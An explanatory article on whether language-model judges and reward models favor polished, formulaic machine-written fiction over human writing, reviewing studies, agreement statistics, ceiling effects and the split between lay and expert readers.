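# Language Model Judges That Favor Polished, Formulaic and Machine-Like Prose

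## How language models judge stories, and what machine-like prose is

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Since about 2023, researchers have also used these models as judges to grade text, including fiction. A judge receives one or two stories and returns a score or a verdict. Several studies have found that judges rate machine-written stories above human-written ones and give high marks to ornate vocabulary, tidy structure and stock phrasing. Some researchers interpret this as a bias toward machine prose. Others think judges' preferences match those of ordinary readers, and a third group attributes the results to flaws in particular judges and expects better models or instructions to correct them.

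Language model judges appeal mostly because they save time and money. Human evaluators are few and expensive (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026, *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*), and fiction is slow to read. The 61,608 stories assembled for *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) average 4,753 words, or about 290 million words in total. At 250 words a minute, one person would need some 19,500 hours, roughly ten working years, to read them once. A model answered 304 questions about each story for about $1,600 in total.

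Older automatic measures are also inexpensive, but unlike language model judges, they need a reference text to compare a story with, and there is no single correct way to tell a story. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) report in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* that such measures correlate poorly with human judgment.

### Two judging formats

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two texts and picks the better one. Suppose, as an invented example, that the task was to write about a woman selling her late father's boat. Story A opens with "The buyer came at nine and kicked the trailer. Ruth told him about the pump." Story B opens with "Grief bloomed in Ruth's chest like a slow tide, and the old boat seemed to breathe with her." The judge is asked which story is better written and answers "B". Verdicts over many pairs can be combined into a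 win rate, or into a ranking by a method like Elo, the rating system from chess. A single verdict doesn't show how much better B is, or whether either story is any good.

In rubric scoring, the judge scores one text at a time on several stated criteria. For example, a judge told to score story B from 1 to 5 on originality, character and style might return 4, 4 and 5, a mean of 4.3. Story A, scored separately in the same way, might get 3, 4 and 3. *LLM Review* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score science-fiction stories from 0 to 5 on five criteria, including character depth and immersive world-building. It ran the judge three times per story and averaged the scores, because the same judge can return different scores for the same text.

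Both formats have mechanical weaknesses unrelated to literary taste. In pairwise comparison, a judge may favor whichever text comes first, so careful studies show each pair twice with the order swapped. Rubric scoring has a similar problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found that judges favor score options at particular positions in the list, and that the order of the criteria also changes the scores. Outside fiction, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested how easily each format is swayed by adding superficial features that judges like. Pairwise verdicts flipped in about 35% of cases and absolute scores in 9%. Rubric scores also tend to fall within a narrow band. In a test on academic papers, *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) traced the apparent advantage of pairwise comparison to where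 on the scale the absolute scores fell, and found that pairwise comparison did not order the papers any better.

### Checking a judge against readers

A judge stands in for readers, so we can test it by giving both the same stories and comparing their verdicts. For pairwise verdicts, the simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of pairs on which judge and reader pick the same text. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) cites an early figure that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on answers to general questions. Agreement can be much lower on creative writing. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), a judge and a human reader compared the same 30 pairs of texts. They agreed on which text followed its instructions better in 63.3% of pairs, and on which was the better piece of writing in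 40.0%.

Raw agreement flatters a judge, since chance alone produces some of it. Cohen's kappa subtracts the chance part:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who agree on 80% of pairs, where chance would give 50%, get a kappa of 0.6; raters who do no better than chance get 0. For the 30 pairs, a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily was 0.544 on instructions and 0.078 on creative quality. With so few pairs and a single reader for each, the exact values are not very reliable. Perhaps more telling, the judge kept its creative verdict in 83.3% of cases when the researchers reversed the order of the pair, so its verdicts were quite stable even though they barely agreed with the readers'.

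When readers and a judge both score stories, researchers usually measure their agreement with a rank correlation such as Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of story pairs that the judge and readers put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, with a correction for ties. It is 1 for identical orderings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) computed tau for 100 human-written stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, which readers and a judge had each scored on 11 qualities. The highest value was 0.31, for elaboration, which is largely a matter of length and detail, while the value for surprise was 0.01.

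Liu and colleagues summarize a test on 1,056 stories in which judges' ratings agreed closely with readers' when ranking story-writing systems, but only moderately or weakly when rating single stories. Averaging over many stories cancels errors that remain in the rating of a single story. A judge may therefore be reasonably good at comparing two models but poor at picking the best of ten drafts.

None of this would expose a judge that simply added a point to every machine-written story, because its rankings within the human-written stories and within the machine-written ones could still match the readers' exactly. To detect this bias, one can subtract the mean score for human-written stories from the mean for machine-written stories, then compare the judge's gap with the readers'. On fluency, Tutone and colleagues' readers gave the human-written stories 3.44 and the machine-written ones 3.63,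 a gap of 0.19 that could easily be chance. The judge gave them 4.43 and 5.00, a gap of 0.57.

The score of 5.00 is the top of the scale, and every machine-written story received it. This is a ceiling effect, in which scores bunch at the top and no longer show differences between texts. It can hide a preference as well as reveal one. On overall creativity, the gap between machine-written and human-written stories was 0.10 for the judge and 0.11 for the readers. These similar gaps are weak evidence of agreement, because the judge had given the human-written stories 4.90 and could not have favored the machine-written ones by more than 0.10.

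### Lay and expert readers

All these measures need a group of readers, and the choice of group can reverse the result. Lay readers have no training in writing or literature, while expert readers have such training or professional experience. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked both kinds to judge pairs of short excerpts blind. Each pair had one excerpt by a trained writer and one by a model, both imitating the same well-known author. The experts were 28 readers from graduate writing programs (MFA), and the lay readers were 516 college-educated people from an online panel. When the models were given only instructions and sample passages, the experts' odds of choosing the machine excerpt for writing quality were 0.13 times their odds of choosing the human one, close to an eightfold preference for the human writer.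 Among lay readers the ratio was 1.82, in favor of the machine.

When the two groups are pooled, the 516 lay readers outweigh the 28 experts. The experts also agreed with one another far more than the lay readers did, with a kappa for writing quality of 0.41 compared with 0.08. A judge may match the majority of lay readers, but it cannot agree closely with them on any single pair, because they hardly agree among themselves.

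Preferences vary even more across studies. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) reanalyzed five sets of human ratings of short narratives. In one, business students preferred the machine's text 57.59% of the time; in another, critics and professional writers did so 2.16% of the time. But the two sets also used different texts. The students compared film synopses by a small model with synopses by average writers, while the experts compared early chatbot stories with fiction from *The New Yorker*. Chakrabarty and colleagues' result is stronger evidence that the readers themselves differ, because both groups read excerpts from the same pool. Researchers have been slow to distinguish expert from lay readers. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), a study of Spanish microfiction, argues for doing so, but a figure such as the one in *Rethinking Creativity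 Evaluation* (2025), where trained readers chose the human narrative as the more creative in 88 of 100 pairs, can easily be repeated as what people in general prefer.

### Perplexity

One property of prose needs no reader at all to measure it. Perplexity is a number for how unexpected a text is to a given model. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens,

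perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × sum of ln P(token) )

Suppose the model gives four successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. The natural logarithms sum to −3.47. Dividing by 4 and changing the sign gives 0.87, so the perplexity is exp(0.87), or about 2.4. If four other tokens get 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2, the logarithms sum to −7.60, the average after changing the sign is 1.90, and the perplexity is about 6.7. A perplexity of 2.4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.4 equally likely tokens each time.

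A stock phrase has low perplexity because the model can easily predict how it ends. Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so the same page can be more predictable to one model than to another. It doesn't measure quality, and a dull sentence and an excellent one may both score low. The familiarity explanation is the hypothesis that judges favor text that has low perplexity for them, whoever wrote it.

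### The habits of machine fiction

Machine-like prose has the habits typical of language model output. People can write it too, and models can be trained to avoid it. When Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a model further on an author's complete works, the share of its excerpts that a commercial detector flagged as machine-written fell from 97% to 3%. The expert readers who had rejected the model's earlier excerpts now leaned toward the new ones.

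The best-known habits of machine-like prose are in its wording. Russell and colleagues mention the overuse of em-dashes and of words like "delve" and "tapestry". Chakrabarty and colleagues list clichés, needless exposition and purple prose, meaning writing overloaded with adjectives, metaphors and solemn phrasing. These signs soon go out of date. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, for instance, uses noticeably fewer em-dashes than its predecessors. Russell and colleagues therefore asked whether machine stories could still be told apart from human ones by their structure alone.

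The study began with 10,272 human-written short stories from Books3, a collection of digitized books. For each story, a model inferred a writing prompt that might have led to it, and five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5) wrote stories from the same prompt. GPT-5.1 turned 600 of the stories into structured outlines under ten headings from narrative theory, such as plot, time and setting. It compared the six versions of each premise and proposed closed questions whose answers differed between them. Merging near-duplicates left 304 questions. Gemini 3 Flash answered these for every story, and a classifier learned from the answers to tell human-written stories from machine-written ones.

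The classifier reached a macro-F1 (a measure of accuracy that gives both classes equal weight) of 93.2% using only the 257 questions that do not concern style, and 85.8% using only the 39 style questions. A classifier that read the raw text reached 99.9%, so wording remains the best sign of machine authorship. But the narrative signs are largely independent of wording. When the researchers had a model edit the clichés and purple prose out of 278 Gemini stories, the narrative classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%.

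Thirty questions separated the two kinds of story consistently across all five models. The table shows some of the clearest differences and the share of stories with each feature.

| Feature | Machine-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Conveys emotion mainly through bodily sensation or metaphor | 81% | 38% |
| Conveys emotion mainly by naming it | 8% | 29% |
| Narrator comments on the theme | 77% | 52% |
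| Dialogue serves philosophical debate | 59% | 34% |
| Smell is a prominent sense | 82% | 57% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Protagonist's choice drives the resolution | 69% | 46% |
| Conflict resolves through inner understanding | 47% | 27% |
| Protagonist's choices are morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
| Refers to other works by name | 24% | 47% |

The machine stories tend to explain their themes, follow a single plot line and end neatly, often with a character accepting something. The human stories generally move around more in time and differ more from one another. But the narrator also comments on the theme in more than half of the human stories, and the differences on the five-point questions are modest (for how openly a story states its moral, 3.94 for machine stories against 3.28 for human ones). The researchers chose the thirty features partly for the size of the gap, so the table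 emphasizes the largest differences.

The findings also depend on models' readings of the stories. Two people who checked the answers agreed well with them (average kappa 0.84), but they checked only 12 stories. The human-written stories are published fiction, some of it by nineteenth-century writers such as Poe, Dickens and Wilde, which may partly explain why the human stories address the reader directly more often. Amateur stories from a web forum, which Tutone and colleagues used as the human material in their test, might look different.

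### Three separate questions

The widest gap in the table between machine and human stories is in bodily emotion, such as a tight chest or a cold sweat. It is now fairly well established that machine stories have this feature. The StoryScope corpus cannot show whether judges reward it or readers dislike it, because no judge or reader scored the stories for quality.

These are easy to confuse, and the argument about bias depends on keeping them separate. If judges reward bodily emotion but human and machine stories contain equal amounts of it, that reward can't raise machine stories above human ones. If readers enjoy it as much as judges do, the judges share a common taste, even if critics dislike it. And if machine stories are full of it and readers are tired of it, but removing it doesn't change the judge's score, the judge must prefer those stories for some other reason.

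Counting features in a corpus answers the first question. The other two require scoring texts, ideally the same text with and without the feature, since a correlation between feature and score may be due to something else associated with both. Marco and colleagues note this limit in their own work, which links readers' preferences to textual features without showing that the features cause them.

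Studies have found that whether readers dislike machine-like prose depends on which readers are asked. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that expert readers chose an excerpt less often the more machine-like a detector rated it, and that measurable features of style, especially cliché density, accounted for 16.4% of the effect. Lay readers did not mark such excerpts down.

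## The view that judges favor machine-written stories where readers do not

Critics of automatic judging claim that judges favor machine-written stories over human-written ones more than readers do. A judge that ranks machine stories first may not be biased, because readers may rank them first too. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), for example, 67% of readers' preference ratings favored the machine story over its human counterpart.

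Researchers have suspected language model judges of favoring machine-written stories for almost as long as they have used such judges. In 2023 *Art or Artifice?*, an earlier study by Tuhin Chakrabarty and other colleagues, adapted a psychological test of creativity to short stories and had experts apply it. Machine stories were three to ten times less likely to pass than stories by professional authors. When ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 applied the same test, they agreed only weakly with the experts on several dimensions. That made them unreliable judges, but not necessarily biased toward machine prose. A 2024 paper by Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel raised the question of bias more directly in its title, *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, and other researchers have since used its method of prompting a model to score stories.

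### One judge and 115 readers

Tutone and colleagues published the most direct test in August 2026. They drew 100 stories at random from WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum where amateurs write stories from one another's ideas. They drew another 100 prompts from the same collection and gave 20 each to five models released in 2025: GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Pro from Google, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. On a website, 115 volunteers read the stories one at a time, without being told who or what had written them, and rated each story they read from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) on 11 qualities. They completed 441 ratings, a little over two per story.

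The judge was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download and run. It also worked blind. It received one story and the definition of one quality in each fresh session, because in early trials its scores for different qualities became similar when it rated all 11 at once.

The table gives the gap between machine and human stories for each quality. A positive number favors the machine.

| Quality | Readers' gap | Judge's gap | Judge's mean for machine stories |
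|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.15 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| Flexibility | 0.19 | 0.64 | 4.98 |
| Fluency | 0.19 | 0.57 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 0.23 | 0.55 | 4.97 |
| Usefulness | 0.09 | 0.54 | 4.07 |
| Effectiveness | 0.16 | 0.39 | 5.00 |
| Value | 0.18 | 0.35 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 0.05 | 0.32 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 0.37 | 0.14 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | −0.13 | 0.13 | 4.90 |
| Creativity overall | 0.11 | 0.10 | 5.00 |

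The judge favored the machine stories on every quality, by 0.40 points on average. The readers' average gap was 0.14, and only their gaps on authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant. Readers found the human stories slightly more surprising, while the judge found the machine stories more surprising.

The originality scores, which measured whether a story avoids clichés and commonplaces, are the critics' best evidence. Readers rated the human and machine stories almost equally, at 3.13 and 3.18. The judge gave the human stories 4.68 and gave all 100 machine stories, which came from five different models, the full 5 points.

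### What a perfect score hides

The ceiling effect seen earlier in the fluency scores occurs on six of the 11 qualities. On each, the judge's gap is as large as the scale allowed, so its real preference may be stronger than the scores reflect. On elaboration, for example, the readers' gap of 0.37 is larger than the judge's 0.14, but the judge's gap could not have been larger because it had already given the human stories 4.86.

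The ceiling also distorts the significance tests. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two sets did not differ. Tutone and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the scores together and checks whether one set tends to rank higher, but not by how much. When scores hardly vary, a tiny gap can be statistically significant. The judge's mean of 4.90 for the creativity of human stories could come from 90 stories scoring 5 and ten scoring 4. Against 100 machine stories that all scored 5, ten lower scores are unlikely to be chance, and the p-value is .004. The readers' gap on creativity was slightly larger, at 0.11, but their scores were spread across the scale, and the p-value is .569.

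The judge's scores show 11 significant differences and the readers' show two, but counting significant results exaggerates the disagreement. On creativity, for example, the two gaps are the same size. A better test is whether the judge's gap exceeds the readers' by more than the noise in both. The published standard errors (how far a mean would typically stray by chance) allow a rough calculation, treating the two sets of scores as independent. On novelty, the judge's gap exceeds the readers' by 0.55, with a standard error of about 0.17. The excess also passes two standard errors, the usual threshold, on flexibility, fluency and authenticity, so on these four qualities the judge clearly favored machine stories more than readers did. Five more qualities lean the same way but are inconclusive, including originality, which falls just short with an excess of 0.27 and a standard error of 0.14.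 Creativity shows no difference, and elaboration leans the other way.

Some of the bunching in the judge's scores may come from its instructions. The readers' scale ran from poor to excellent, but the judge's prompt defined 5 as "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence for the aspect" and 3 as the score for ambiguous cases. A competent 400-word story can offer clear evidence of vivid detail without being excellent. A judge that took the wording literally would give most stories a 5. Roughly this happened to the human stories too, whose mean scores were 4.20 or higher on every aspect except usefulness.

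### Agreement on single stories

A judge can also rank stories differently from readers. On the human-written stories, Llama 3.3's rank correlation with readers was 0.23 for overall creativity, near zero for surprise, and no higher than 0.31 on any measure. This comparison leaves out the machine stories, because their identical scores cannot be ranked. The correlations are evidence that the model judges amateur fiction poorly, which is a separate fault from favoring machine fiction.

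Even a good judge could not have scored very high here, because each story's reader score is the average of about two people's ratings, and Chakrabarty and colleagues found that lay readers barely agree with one another. Judges can do better where readers agree. Liu and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which readers agreed strongly about the psychological depth of stories (0.72, where 1 is perfect). Judges' correlation with those readers averaged 0.51 and reached 0.68 for empathy.

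Noise among readers doesn't fully explain why judges and readers differ, though. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, tested seven judges on 200 short literary texts in Persian, often a single poetic sentence about love, longing or despair. People wrote half of them and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the other half. Five graduate students rated every text from 1 to 3, and the judges used the same questionnaire. The students were about equally consistent with one another on originality and attractiveness (0.395 and 0.399, where 1 means complete consistency). Yet on the human-written texts, the judges' ratings matched the students' moderately on originality (average rank correlation 0.396) and hardly at all on attractiveness (0.073).

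The judges' accuracy differed between human and machine texts for some qualities. The average correlation for overall creativity was 0.339 for human texts and 0.196 for machine texts, and for emotion it was 0.196 and 0.089. For originality and elaboration, the correlations were about the same for both sources. Modarres and colleagues compared rankings within each group and did not report whether the judges gave either group higher scores, so their results are evidence only about accuracy. Giving the judges examples, pooling their votes and having them debate did not consistently improve their accuracy.

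Judges tend to agree with readers on qualities that can be counted. In the Persian texts, the number of distinct content words correlated at 0.67 with the students' elaboration ratings, and on the human-written texts it matched those ratings significantly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge overall. Similarly, Tutone and colleagues found that readers' creativity scores rose with their scores for novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity, while the judge's creativity scores rose most with its scores for elaboration and were unrelated to its scores for surprise. The judge apparently scored detail as creativity. This is only a hint, however, because it gave every machine story and nearly every human story a 5 for creativity, so the pattern depends on a few amateur stories that scored lower.

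The judge's scores for all 11 qualities also fell as perplexity rose, most clearly for originality and novelty, even though an original story should be harder to predict. Readers' scores showed the same tendency more weakly, with a correlation no stronger than −0.23. Among the machine stories alone, however, the judge's scores rose slightly with perplexity. The paper also gives two accounts of which model computed the perplexity, the judge itself in one place and the smaller Llama 3 8B in another. If it was the smaller model, the figures do not directly measure how predictable the stories were to the judge.

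### Other explanations for the gap

The judge, Llama 3.3, preferred machine stories to amateur ones. Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but neither Llama 3.3 nor any other Meta model wrote any of the stories. The cause could be something the five models share with Llama, such as habits of phrasing, or something that most polished writing has and most forum posts lack. The researchers used only this judge, a model from 2024, and note that newer commercial models might behave differently.

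The human stories weaken the comparison because they are amateur work, which readers rated at about 3 out of 5. A judge that marked them down for clumsy sentences would sometimes be right. But the readers could notice clumsy sentences too, and on fluency they favored the machine stories by only a third as much as the judge did. The comparison with published fiction would be more informative, because poor grammar in the human stories could not explain a preference for the machine's.

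The two sets of stories also differ in ways besides authorship. They respond to different prompts, although random selection should keep that from favoring either side much. The models had to write between 200 and 500 words, while the forum's writers had no such limit. If length affects scores for detail or fluency, this difference could have widened or narrowed the gaps in both the readers' and the judge's scores.

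The usefulness row of the table should probably be ignored. Usefulness was defined as how well the story answers the prompt, but the judge received only the definition and the story. Its usefulness scores were the lowest and most scattered of all, as one would expect without the prompt.

Of the 115 readers, 105 were native Italian speakers, and the website offered every story in both English and Italian. Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories, and each of the other models translated its own. Anyone who chose Italian was therefore reading a machine's sentences even when a human had written the story. This could have hidden differences in wording that were plain in the English, making readers seem more indifferent than they would have been in English.

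Finally, the readers were professors, researchers, students and people outside universities, not a panel of writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues' results suggest that expert readers might have disagreed with the judge far more, though they might also have disliked the Reddit stories.

### Reward models and the human story

The same complaint applies to reward models, which are trained to output a quality score. Developers often use these scores to train other models, so a reward model's bias toward machine prose could affect every model trained with it. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces StoryRMB, a benchmark that tests how well reward models pick the story that people prefer. Each of its 1,133 items has a premise and four stories, one marked as preferred. A model gets the item right if it scores that story highest, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

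The models had to pick the preferred story out of four. In 624 of the items all four stories are machine-written, and in 509 the preferred story is human-written and the other three come from models. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, was the best existing model and scored 66.3%. Several dedicated reward models did worse than guessing. One scored 14.9%, and another, built for writing quality, scored 24.0%. The existing models did much worse on the items with a human story, and Xia and colleagues conclude that they tend to favor machine prose.

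The strength of that conclusion depends on what "preferred" means, which differs between the two halves of the benchmark. For the machine-only items, four language models scored the stories. In the 230 items where they disagreed strongly, people ranked the stories from scratch. In the other 394, the models' average score set the order and people checked it, but the models' order stood if a checker couldn't decide. A judge's accuracy on the machine-only items is therefore partly its agreement with other model judges, so one would expect it to be high.

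For the items with a human story, the researchers assumed that the human story was the best of the four and asked annotators, students who had majored in English, only to confirm this. They dropped the 91 of the original 600 items that annotators marked as unsure, leaving 509 in which the human story is the right answer. Blind readers choosing freely would probably have picked a machine story at least some of the time, as readers in *LLMs Generate Kitsch* did more often than not. A judge that picks a machine story here is therefore disagreeing with an assumption that annotators confirmed, which is weaker evidence that its preferences differ from readers' than disagreeing with their free choice would be.

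The researchers spell out only one numerical contrast. They used the scoring method of Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel to pick the best story in each item, and it succeeded on 94% of the machine-only comparisons and 54% of those with a human story. Part of this large drop must come from the way the two sets of labels were made. The 54% also doesn't show a preference for machine stories, because the method still chose the human story more often than not. If it was choosing among four stories, as in the rest of the benchmark, it picked the human one more than twice as often as chance would. If it was choosing between two, as the researchers' word "pairs" might suggest, its success rate was close to chance.

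Xia and colleagues also trained a reward model, StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs of stories. Some pairs matched a story on a Chinese literary site with a less widely read one. About 30,000 matched a human story with a copy that a model had deliberately made worse, for instance by changing the ending. In another 10,000, two models continued a story, and the preferred continuation was the one by the model that had been shown what the human writer did next. The version built on Qwen3 8B reached 75.0% on the benchmark, up from 53.5% before training. The version built on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 24.3% to 61.4%, still behind GPT-4o.

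StoryReward did better than existing models on items with a human story but worse on items with only machine stories. The researchers take its results on the human items as a sign that it is closer to human preferences. It may instead have learned to favor human writing, since much of its training data treated the human story, or the one closer to it, as the better one. When the researchers first trained a model directly on human stories against machine ones, it scored below 30% on the benchmark, probably because it had learned surface signs of human authorship instead of quality. The final model still shows traces of this, as it tends to choose stories with more extreme variation in sentence length, which is typical of human prose, than the benchmark's preferred stories have.

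A separate test gives stronger evidence that StoryReward can tell better machine-written stories from worse ones. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and people ranked them, with two annotators working independently and a third settling disagreements. StoryReward and other reward models then each picked one story from every set of 16, and StoryReward's pick was the worse one in fewer than 30% of comparisons. The test included no human-written stories, so it doesn't show whether StoryReward treats human and machine writing fairly.

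### A judge that preferred the human plots

At least one language model judge has favored human-written stories. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, which first appeared in August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 150 film plots written by people and 150 written by language models on a scale from 1 to 5. The human plots averaged 2.69 and the machine plots 2.02. The trained readers in the same study also strongly preferred the human plots.

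The researchers instead criticized the judge for finding almost everything unoriginal. They counted a plot as creative if the judge gave it at least 4 for both logic and originality. Only 3 of the 150 human plots qualified, and none of the machine plots did. Using this threshold to tell human plots from machine plots gave the right answer 51% of the time, about the same as chance. Much of that poor result comes from where the threshold was set. The two groups' average scores differ by 0.67 points, and a lower threshold would have made better use of that difference. The study also reports a very weak correlation of 0.159 between a judge and human reviewers, but they were rating how much research papers contribute to their field, based on the introductions, so the result isn't evidence about fiction.

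This judge favored the human side while Tutone and colleagues' judge favored the machines, but the two studies differ in almost every respect, so no single cause can be isolated. They used different models as judges, and the human texts in one were synopses of films, which had gone through professional writers and producers, while those in the other were forum posts. The instructions may matter as much. The film study tried several prompts and reported the one that worked best, which had the judge list strengths and weaknesses before scoring four separate criteria. When the researchers simply asked for a novelty score, the results bunched in the middle and upper part of the scale, and in some cases nearly every text got the same number. Something similar happened with Llama 3.3, which received one definition and no instruction to analyze the story first.

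The use of synopses may also have helped the human writers, because a synopsis recounts events and has little room for ornate description or a solemn last line. When the researchers had the judge score three human-written accounts of the same films, from Wikipedia and two sites that summarize plots, the averages were 2.85, 2.85 and 2.65. Changing the wording moved the score by at most 0.2, much less than the gap between human and machine plots. The judge seems to have responded mainly to the events, where the films had the advantage. Film synopses are therefore a poor test of whether judges favor the prose style of machine stories.

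## The view that judges share the taste of ordinary readers

Judges may favor machine-written stories because most people do. In several studies, lay readers preferred the machine's story, and the strong objections came from people with training in writing. If that pattern holds generally, a judge that ranks machine fiction first predicts the public's preferences fairly well but critics' preferences badly. Whether this counts as a fault depends on whose opinion the judge is supposed to predict.

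A judge and lay readers can pick the same winner without sharing the same taste. The judge might prefer it by a much wider margin or for other reasons. To find out whether their tastes match, researchers need lay readers, expert readers and judges to score the same stories.

### The same stories, scored by three groups

*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) compared stories by 60 people and 60 language models. Each did a task that psychologists use to measure creativity, which was to write a story of at most five sentences containing three given words, such as "stamp, letter, send" or "gloom, payment, exist". The instructions ruled out the obvious plot, so a story with the stamp words could not just be about posting a letter. The researchers recruited the human writers, who were ordinary British residents,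 through an online panel. The models ranged from small ones with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to leading systems of 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The researchers kept the 431 stories that were three to seven sentences long. The expert readers were two graduate psychology students with creative writing experience. Each scored every story on a five-point scale for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness, and guessed whether the author was a person or a model, without knowing who had written it. The lay readers were 96 people from the same online panel, who answered the same questions about 273 of the stories. Each of these stories had five lay readers, and the researchers took the median of their ratings. Three language model judges (Claude, Gemini and GPT-4) scored all 431 stories, and the researchers averaged their scores.

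In the table, a gap is the machine stories' mean minus the human stories' mean, so a negative number favors the human writers.

| | Expert readers | Lay readers | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity of human stories | 3.58 | 2.45 | 2.41 |
| Creativity of machine stories | 2.33 | 3.65 | 4.26 |
| Gap in creativity | −1.25 | 1.19 | 1.85 |
| Gap in originality | −1.26 | 0.99 | 1.89 |
| Gap in surprise | −1.52 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
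| Gap in effectiveness | −1.70 | 0.63 | 1.28 |
| Correct guesses of authorship | 94% | 81% | 71% |

On creativity, the experts rated the human stories 1.25 points above the machine stories, while the lay readers rated them 1.19 points below. The judges, like the lay readers, rated the human stories lower. Within each group, scores for the four qualities rose and fell together (for the judges, the correlations were between 0.92 and 0.99), so the four rows of gaps are closer to one overall rating than to four separate ones.

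The judges also favored the machine stories much more strongly than the lay readers did. Their gap between machine and human stories was about one and a half times as large as the lay readers' on creativity and roughly twice as large on the other qualities. Both groups gave the human stories almost the same creativity score, but the judges scored the machine stories 0.61 points higher. If scores follow a bell curve, a random machine story would outscore a random human story about 86% of the time with lay readers and 97% of the time with the judges.

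The excess is unlikely to be due to chance. The two gaps differ by 0.66, and the published t-values (each gap divided by its standard error) imply standard errors of about 0.09 for the lay readers' gap and 0.06 for the judges'. Part of the excess could still come from how the two groups used the scale. A lay reader who clicks at random pulls both averages toward the middle and narrows the gap, although taking the median of five ratings reduces this effect. Lay readers also rated only 273 of the 431 stories.

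Any judge from 2024 may be out of date, and so may the 60 story-writing models, which include many small ones that few people would choose for fiction today. The stories are only five sentences long, which leaves little room for character, pacing or an ending that depends on earlier events. The findings are better evidence about first impressions of prose than about fiction as people normally read it.

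### Vocabulary and sameness

To find out why the groups differed, Ismayilzada and colleagues measured the stories. The machine stories were longer and had more distinct words and more complicated sentences, but they were also much more alike. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the machine stories and "in the heart of a" 20 times, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human ones. The researchers used GPT-4 to summarize the themes. It described the machine stories in terms of magical transformations and mysterious transactions, and the human ones in terms of human nature, everyday dealings and responsibilities.

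The researchers then ran a regression, a calculation that estimates how a score changes with each of several measures while the others stay fixed. It had the form

creativity score = constant + b₁ × semantic diversity + b₂ × vocabulary size + … + b₆ × syntactic complexity

and they fitted it separately to the scores of each group.

A story's semantic diversity is its average distance from all the other stories written for the same three words. A separate model turned each story into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the distance between two stories is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists. This distance is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. If nine stories are about enchanted letters and a tenth is about a serial killer who stamps his victims, the tenth has the highest semantic diversity. Vocabulary size is the number of distinct words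 in the story.

Novelty here means how far the typical distance between a story's main words differs from the average across all stories, and surprise means how much that distance changes from one sentence to the next. Lexical diversity is the share of word sequences in a story that do not repeat, and syntactic complexity is how deeply its sentences nest phrases. An asterisk marks coefficients statistically significant at the 5% level.

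| Measure | Expert readers | Lay readers | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic diversity | 0.56* | −0.32* | −0.58* |
| Vocabulary size | 0.03 | 0.37* | 0.42* |
| Novelty | −0.03 | −0.20* | −0.21* |
| Surprise | 0.09* | −0.08 | −0.08* |
| Lexical diversity | 0.09* | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Syntactic complexity | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.06 |

Lay readers and judges gave higher creativity scores to stories with larger vocabularies and lower scores to stories that were unlike the rest. Experts gave the unusual stories higher scores and did not favor larger vocabularies. Ismayilzada and colleagues suggest that complicated prose makes a story seem more creative than it is to untrained readers. Since a longer story nearly always has more distinct words, the effect of vocabulary may partly be an effect of length.

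The judges' coefficients for vocabulary and novelty match the lay readers' within the margin of error, but their penalty for semantic diversity is nearly twice as large, a difference of about four standard errors. This suggests that the judges marked down unusual stories more severely than lay readers did.

This interpretation has a weakness, because the regression pooled human and machine stories without controlling for authorship. Machine stories had large vocabularies and resembled one another, so vocabulary and semantic diversity partly indicate whether a human or a machine wrote a story. If the judges liked machine stories only for their clean grammar, their scores would still rise with vocabulary and fall with semantic diversity. Running the regression on the machine stories alone would show whether judges and lay readers reward these features themselves. The same problem affects the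 experts' coefficients in the opposite direction.

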